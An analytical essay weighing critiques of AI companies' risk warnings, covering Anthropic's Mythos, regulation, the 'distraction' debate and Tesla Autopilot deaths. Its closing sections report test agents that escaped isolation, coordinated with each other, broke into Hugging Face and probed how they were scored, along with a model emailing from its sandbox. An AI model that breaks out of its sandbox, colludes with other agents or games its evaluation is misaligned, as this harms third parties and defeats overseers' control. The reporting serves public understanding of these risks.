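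In his May flyingpenguin post about the 75-cent audit, Ottenheimer says that Anthropic has "inverted" this problem. He argues that nobody, including Anthropic's outside auditors, can measure the quality of Mythos, because Anthropic has not published the exploits or a version of its tests that others could rerun. Customers are therefore paying five times the price of Opus for something they can't evaluate. He extends the argument to Anthropic's ordinary service. After complaints that its models had gotten worse, Anthropic acknowledged some degradation but denied that it was intentional. Ottenheimer replied that customers can't check how much effort the model puts into each request.

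The argument applies better to the public than to Glasswing's members. A member can run Mythos and a cheaper model on its own code and compare the results. Mozilla didn't have to take Anthropic's word for the flaws it fixed in Firefox. The free credits resemble a test drive, which is one way for an honest seller to escape Akerlof's problem. Outsiders, including the officials and journalists who had to decide how seriously to take the warning, had no such opportunity in April. The complaint about the ordinary service is also reasonable, because trying a service is little help if the seller can change it afterwards.

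### Who repeated the claims?

Praise for Mythos came before the evidence. The day after the launch, on 8 April, Carvão (2026) called Glasswing "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*.

Ottenheimer was angrier about an emergency briefing that the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP published within six days of the launch. Its contributors included Schneier, Ottenheimer's co-author, and Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. By Ottenheimer's account, the briefing repeated the "thousands" of vulnerabilities and the 72% success rate in the Firefox test, and based a 90-day emergency programme on them. It made a serious omission by leaving out the second Firefox test, which had a far lower success rate.

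He returned to the briefing in flyingpenguin's *How SANS Mythos Marketing Disappoints Defenders*. SANS sells security training, and he argues that it and other companies quoted in the coverage would earn less if whole classes of flaw disappeared. He then suggests rewriting old software in memory-safe languages, which stop programs from misusing a computer's memory. The briefing never mentions this remedy. Microsoft has attributed about 70% of its catalogued vulnerabilities to memory errors, and CISA recommended these languages while Easterly ran it. Ottenheimer thinks AI could make the rewriting much cheaper.

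The missing remedy is stronger evidence than the profit motive. Almost everyone who gives security advice, including Ottenheimer, earns money from insecurity, so having that motive doesn't show whether the advice is good. The omission may also have a practical explanation, since few organisations could rewrite their software in 90 days. Ottenheimer acknowledges that the briefing recommended removing unnecessary code and setting decoys for attackers, and that a SANS executive's summary skipped the section on decoys.

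His charge that the National Academies "launders" Anthropic's marketing is weaker. The Academies advise the US government on science, and in June they published a report on AI and cybersecurity. Ottenheimer says one of its charts lists Mythos at 83.1% on the CyberGym benchmark and credits a 2025 paper whose authors never tested the model. If so, the Academies should have told readers that the score came from Anthropic. But he also says the score has been "repeatedly proven false". The AISLE experiment he cites did not use CyberGym, so it does not show that the score is false, even if the score is unconfirmed.

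The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is more sceptical than Ottenheimer's post suggests. It warns that no widely accepted method exists for evaluating AI's hacking abilities, and that controlled access to advanced models is unlikely to last. Its opening chapter bases its concern on several years of progress in AI and does not mention Mythos. The report makes no formal recommendations, which also weakens Ottenheimer's claim that its use of the score "is turning into policy".

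IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, which called for urgent action from policymakers, cited independent evaluations as well as Anthropic's own.

### Did Anthropic capture its regulators?

In April Ottenheimer wrote that the story of Mythos had "fully captured" America's financial and economic leadership. That became harder to believe in June, when officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its new models, because a company that has captured its regulators can usually keep its best products on the market. Officials lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Ottenheimer took Anthropic's side. In flyingpenguin's *Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State*, he accused the White House of bullying the company based on a report by Amazon, an Anthropic investor, that the officials responsible had apparently not read.

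Ottenheimer could answer that the alarm persuaded the government even if Anthropic never gained control over it. Once officials believe a model is a kind of weapon, they can use that belief against its maker. But in that case the warning was a risky way to make money, and "regulatory capture" is the wrong term for what followed.

A milder version of the charge is more plausible. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) argues that Mythos pushed Washington from free deployment towards "an ad hoc licensing regime". The Algorithmic Bridge observes that the new federal framework looks like a general version of what Anthropic already does, though its author does not doubt the company's honesty. A company can comply with rules modelled on its own practices at little cost, while its rivals may have to spend a lot to do so.

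State laws offer another test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), will require annual independent audits from 2028.

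These laws burden companies of Anthropic's size and spare small competitors, which is the opposite of what incumbents usually want when they capture a regulator. They are only a partial test of regulatory capture, because California and New York passed theirs in 2025, before Mythos existed, and because a rich company can afford the paperwork. Independent audits are harder to explain as a favour to Anthropic, since they would let outsiders do some of the checking Ottenheimer has been asking for.

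### Can a profitable warning be true?

The Obsolete Newsletter argued in late 2024 that if fear of AI were simply good for business, more technology executives would spread it. It collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about human extinction and found that only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg had described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, OpenAI and Meta had also fought SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill. The newsletter added that some prominent people who warn of extinction, such as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, have no company to promote.

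This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is weaker evidence against Ottenheimer's case, because one company can profit from a warning that its competitors dislike, and Anthropic was warning about hacking, not extinction. A reader of the newsletter suggested that OpenAI's Sam Altman had played up the danger while he needed funding and played it down once safety became expensive. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this was possible, but thought Altman had probably believed his early warnings. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true.

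The research group METR carried out such a check in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

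METR takes misalignment seriously, and like Ottenheimer it wants evidence that outsiders can examine. If AI companies sell fear, as Ottenheimer argues, Anthropic should be overstating the danger of its models, but METR complained that Anthropic had not done enough to show they were safe.

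## Do warnings about AGI and extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics of the AI industry argue that talk of AGI and human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They reason that journalists, officials and the public can attend to only so many problems at once, and that speculative disasters are more dramatic than actual injuries and so take attention away from them. In their view, companies then escape blame for the products they have already sold, because people are discussing future machines instead.

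Ottenheimer shares the concern about blame, but his argument is narrower. In a June 2026 flyingpenguin post on the National Academies, he calls Anthropic's danger warnings "self-serving FUD marketing". The post is about hacking and does not discuss AGI or extinction. He ends by comparing Anthropic's claims to early printed witch-hunting manuals, above all the *Malleus Maleficarum*, which got women killed over a threat that did not exist. If the comparison holds, a false warning does harm directly, because people in authority act on it. But the comparison fits Mythos poorly, because witchcraft was imaginary, while outside testers have measured the model's hacking ability.

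The full distraction argument comes mainly from people other than Ottenheimer. Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in a philosophy paper on arguments against AI existential risk, list the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among its proponents. Clegg was Meta's head of global affairs until 2025, so playing down extinction risk can evidently suit an AI company too. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a milder version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They object to extreme optimism as well as extreme pessimism, and say they take long-term risks seriously.

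### What Ottenheimer said about Tesla in 2016

Ottenheimer's examples of present harm in his 2016 keynote included a shopping-mall security robot that ran over a toddler. He also cited ProPublica's finding that a program for predicting reoffending falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. His main example, then and since, has been Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

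Ottenheimer says he was warning about Tesla by 2016, and the record supports him. His slides reproduce a tweet from 17 April that year about a video in which Joshua Brown's Tesla swerved to avoid a merging truck. Brown admitted he hadn't been watching. Ottenheimer wrote that a "human far earlier detects what Tesla blind to". Brown died 20 days after the tweet, when his car hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), he was using Autopilot's cruise control and lane-keeping at the time.

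In the tweet, Ottenheimer identified the weakness but did not predict a death. His broader warning, that letting such machines make life-or-death decisions might "create hell on earth", came in August, after the crash. Brown was also not the first to die. Gao Yaning had been killed in a Tesla in China that January, and his family said Autopilot was on, though few people outside China heard about it until September.

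*Self-Driving Cars Could "Create Hell on Earth"* (Wagenseil, 2016) reports that Ottenheimer, in his keynote, held Brown just as responsible as Tesla because Brown had relied on the car to keep him safe. On one slide, he estimated that Brown had 11 seconds to react after his car came over a hill 1,000 feet from the truck, assuming he was driving at the 65 mph speed limit. Brown was actually doing 74 mph, which gave him about nine seconds, still long enough to brake. The NTSB reached a similar view in 2017, blaming the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on automation, which it said Tesla's design had allowed.

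He also said self-driving cars could barely handle freeways and would not be able to deal with city traffic, a prediction that has proved wrong. Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, carries paying passengers on city streets without a driver, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Waymo's cars have no driver to lull into inattention, however, so we can learn little about Autopilot from their record.

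### Musk's arithmetic and Ottenheimer's

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, thought the critics were wrong and that the statistics favored Autopilot. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla called Brown's death a "statistical inevitability", since drivers had covered 130 million miles on Autopilot with no other known death, while ordinary cars had about one death per 100 million miles. Musk told the magazine to "do the bloody math". Slashdot's *Tesla's Autopilot Software Could Save Half a Million Lives Every Year* quotes his claim that Autopilot could have prevented about half of the world's more than one million annual road deaths.

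A single death can't support that claim, because one death in 130 million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 23 million miles and one in about 5 billion. If Gao's car was on Autopilot, the average was already one death per 65 million miles, which is worse than Tesla's figure for ordinary cars. Ottenheimer also objects that human drivers were supervising all those miles, which is another reason not to credit the software for the safety record.

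His own figures also need correcting. In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation covering 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Twenty-nine people died in those crashes, and Ottenheimer's flyingpenguin post on the findings said there had officially been "29 avoidable deaths" from Autopilot's design. But in about half of the crashes, NHTSA found that Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault, the crash was otherwise unrelated, or there was too little data to judge. The post also gives a firmer figure of 14 deaths in 211 crashes where the front of a Tesla hit something in its path.

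Ottenheimer then compared the 29 deaths with the 44 that the website Tesladeaths.com had compiled from local journalism, and presented the gap as evidence of a cover-up. But the two counts cover different periods. Brown's death, for example, happened too early to be included in NHTSA's count. Ottenheimer also wrote that more than 80% of crashes were allegedly "hidden from authorities by design". According to NHTSA, Tesla receives data mainly from crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, which are about 18% of those reported to police. The missing crashes are therefore mostly milder ones and unlikely to include many deaths.

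NHTSA said its count might be incomplete because of gaps in Tesla's data. By October 2025, reported deaths involving versions of Autopilot had risen to 65, of which 54 had been verified by NHTSA investigations or expert testimony. Ottenheimer was right that the problem was serious, but he overstated the 2024 report's findings.

Tesla's manual told drivers to pay attention while Musk promoted Autopilot as something more capable. Ottenheimer's best criticism of Musk is that this contradiction was more dangerous than either message alone. NHTSA also found that Tesla combined a "weak driver engagement system" with software that let drivers do too much, and that the name Autopilot was misleading. Ottenheimer obscures his criticism with ridicule. He likens Tesla's admirers to a cult and writes that "Enron lied less", but crash statistics cannot support a comparison with Enron's accounting fraud.

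Tesla is a good example of a company escaping blame, but hype did more to protect it than talk of extinction. Musk has warned that AI could threaten humanity, yet he defended Autopilot in 2016 by promising that it would save lives. The timing also doesn't fit the idea that extinction talk protected Tesla. According to the NTSB, NHTSA began its first investigation of Autopilot in June 2016. It closed that investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect and opened a larger one in 2021, before extinction became a common subject in politics. Tesla recalled its US cars with Autopilot in December 2023, the same year the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about extinction.

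### Amodei's answer to "doomerism"

Ottenheimer's June post also mixes criticism with ridicule. He says Anthropic "wants to play God" and asks whether it is the "Lance Armstrong of LLMs", after the cyclist who denied doping for years. The comparison implies deliberate fraud, but he offers no evidence of it. His serious complaint is that only Anthropic can verify its own claims.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already tried to distance himself from prophets of doom in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay rejects "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of treating AI risk. In a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he denies even that something will go wrong "by default". He says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant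 costs", but he is more cautious about laws that impose costs on everyone, since bad ones could become "safety theater".

According to Fortune (2026), the essay covers job losses, the concentration of wealth and power, biological weapons, and AI that escapes human control. These subjects don't divide neatly into present harm and speculation.

Amodei is less sober in his opening, which describes a "rite of passage" and "almost unimaginable power". Some people more pessimistic than he is have complained that the essay caricatures them. The essay also leaves open Ottenheimer's main question of who decides which risks are credible enough to justify action. A company with private evidence has an advantage in that argument.

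### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

The best direct test of the second premise is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about different kinds of harm.

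The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes the public forget about bias or misinformation.

The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions, because they did not test regulators, research funding or the courts. People can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a regulator has to decide which cases its staff will investigate, and a foundation has to decide which projects to fund. The experiments also measured responses to only a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of coverage.

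Critics have mostly offered anecdotes as evidence that extinction warnings distract regulators. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a speech in September 2023 by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. She repeated the extinction warning, praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction changed her policy. The EU still adopted the Act in 2024, and its rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing address the kind of present harms that critics said extinction warnings would push aside.

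A warning of catastrophe can also direct attention to ordinary defects. Ottenheimer (2017) did this in *Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War*, where he warned of a "catastrophic-level failure" and argued that the risk made the robustness of data "a far more immediate concern". Some of the work needed to prevent a remote disaster may also help prevent the next accident.

Where work on extinction risk competes with work on present harm, the right division of effort depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people should count that as eight million expected deaths, far more than Autopilot has caused. Ottenheimer's standard of evidence gives reason to question that estimate, because nobody can check it the way they can check a crash report. But uncertainty about the probability doesn't make it zero, and calling the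 risk a distraction assumes that it is small without showing it.

### Do companies escape blame?

A more recent event makes the third premise harder to defend. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI. The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

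So the warnings have given the companies' opponents something to use in court. A chief executive who has said in public that a product might be catastrophic can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw the danger. The suit is new, however, and may well fail. It also concerns future danger, so even a victory would not compensate anyone AI has already hurt.

Ordinary liability law has done more for those people. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash that killed a young woman, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla had blamed the driver and said it would appeal. The verdict came six years after the crash, but that delay is hard to attribute to talk of extinction.

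### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and joined in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

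Much of this fits Ottenheimer's picture of a careless company. OpenAI ran a dangerous test, the test's isolation failed, and another business suffered. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The incident also fits the warnings about losing control. In his June post, Ottenheimer had discounted an episode in which Mythos sent an email from inside its sandbox, because the model had been told to try. That explanation doesn't apply here, since attacking an outside company was not part of OpenAI's test. Agents trying to find out how they will be graded also resemble the cleaning robot in Google's 2016 safety guide, which covers up a mess to earn its reward. Ottenheimer had classed that problem under "avoid cost", but ten years later it looks like a fair description of a real security failure.

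None of this shows that AI is likely to cause extinction. METR describes agents preoccupied with a score, and OpenAI, which called the break-in a "warning shot", was able to stop and study it. But negligence and loss of control can both explain the break-in, and loss of control can strengthen a case based on negligence. California has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, and researchers had warned for years that capable agents might escape their tests.
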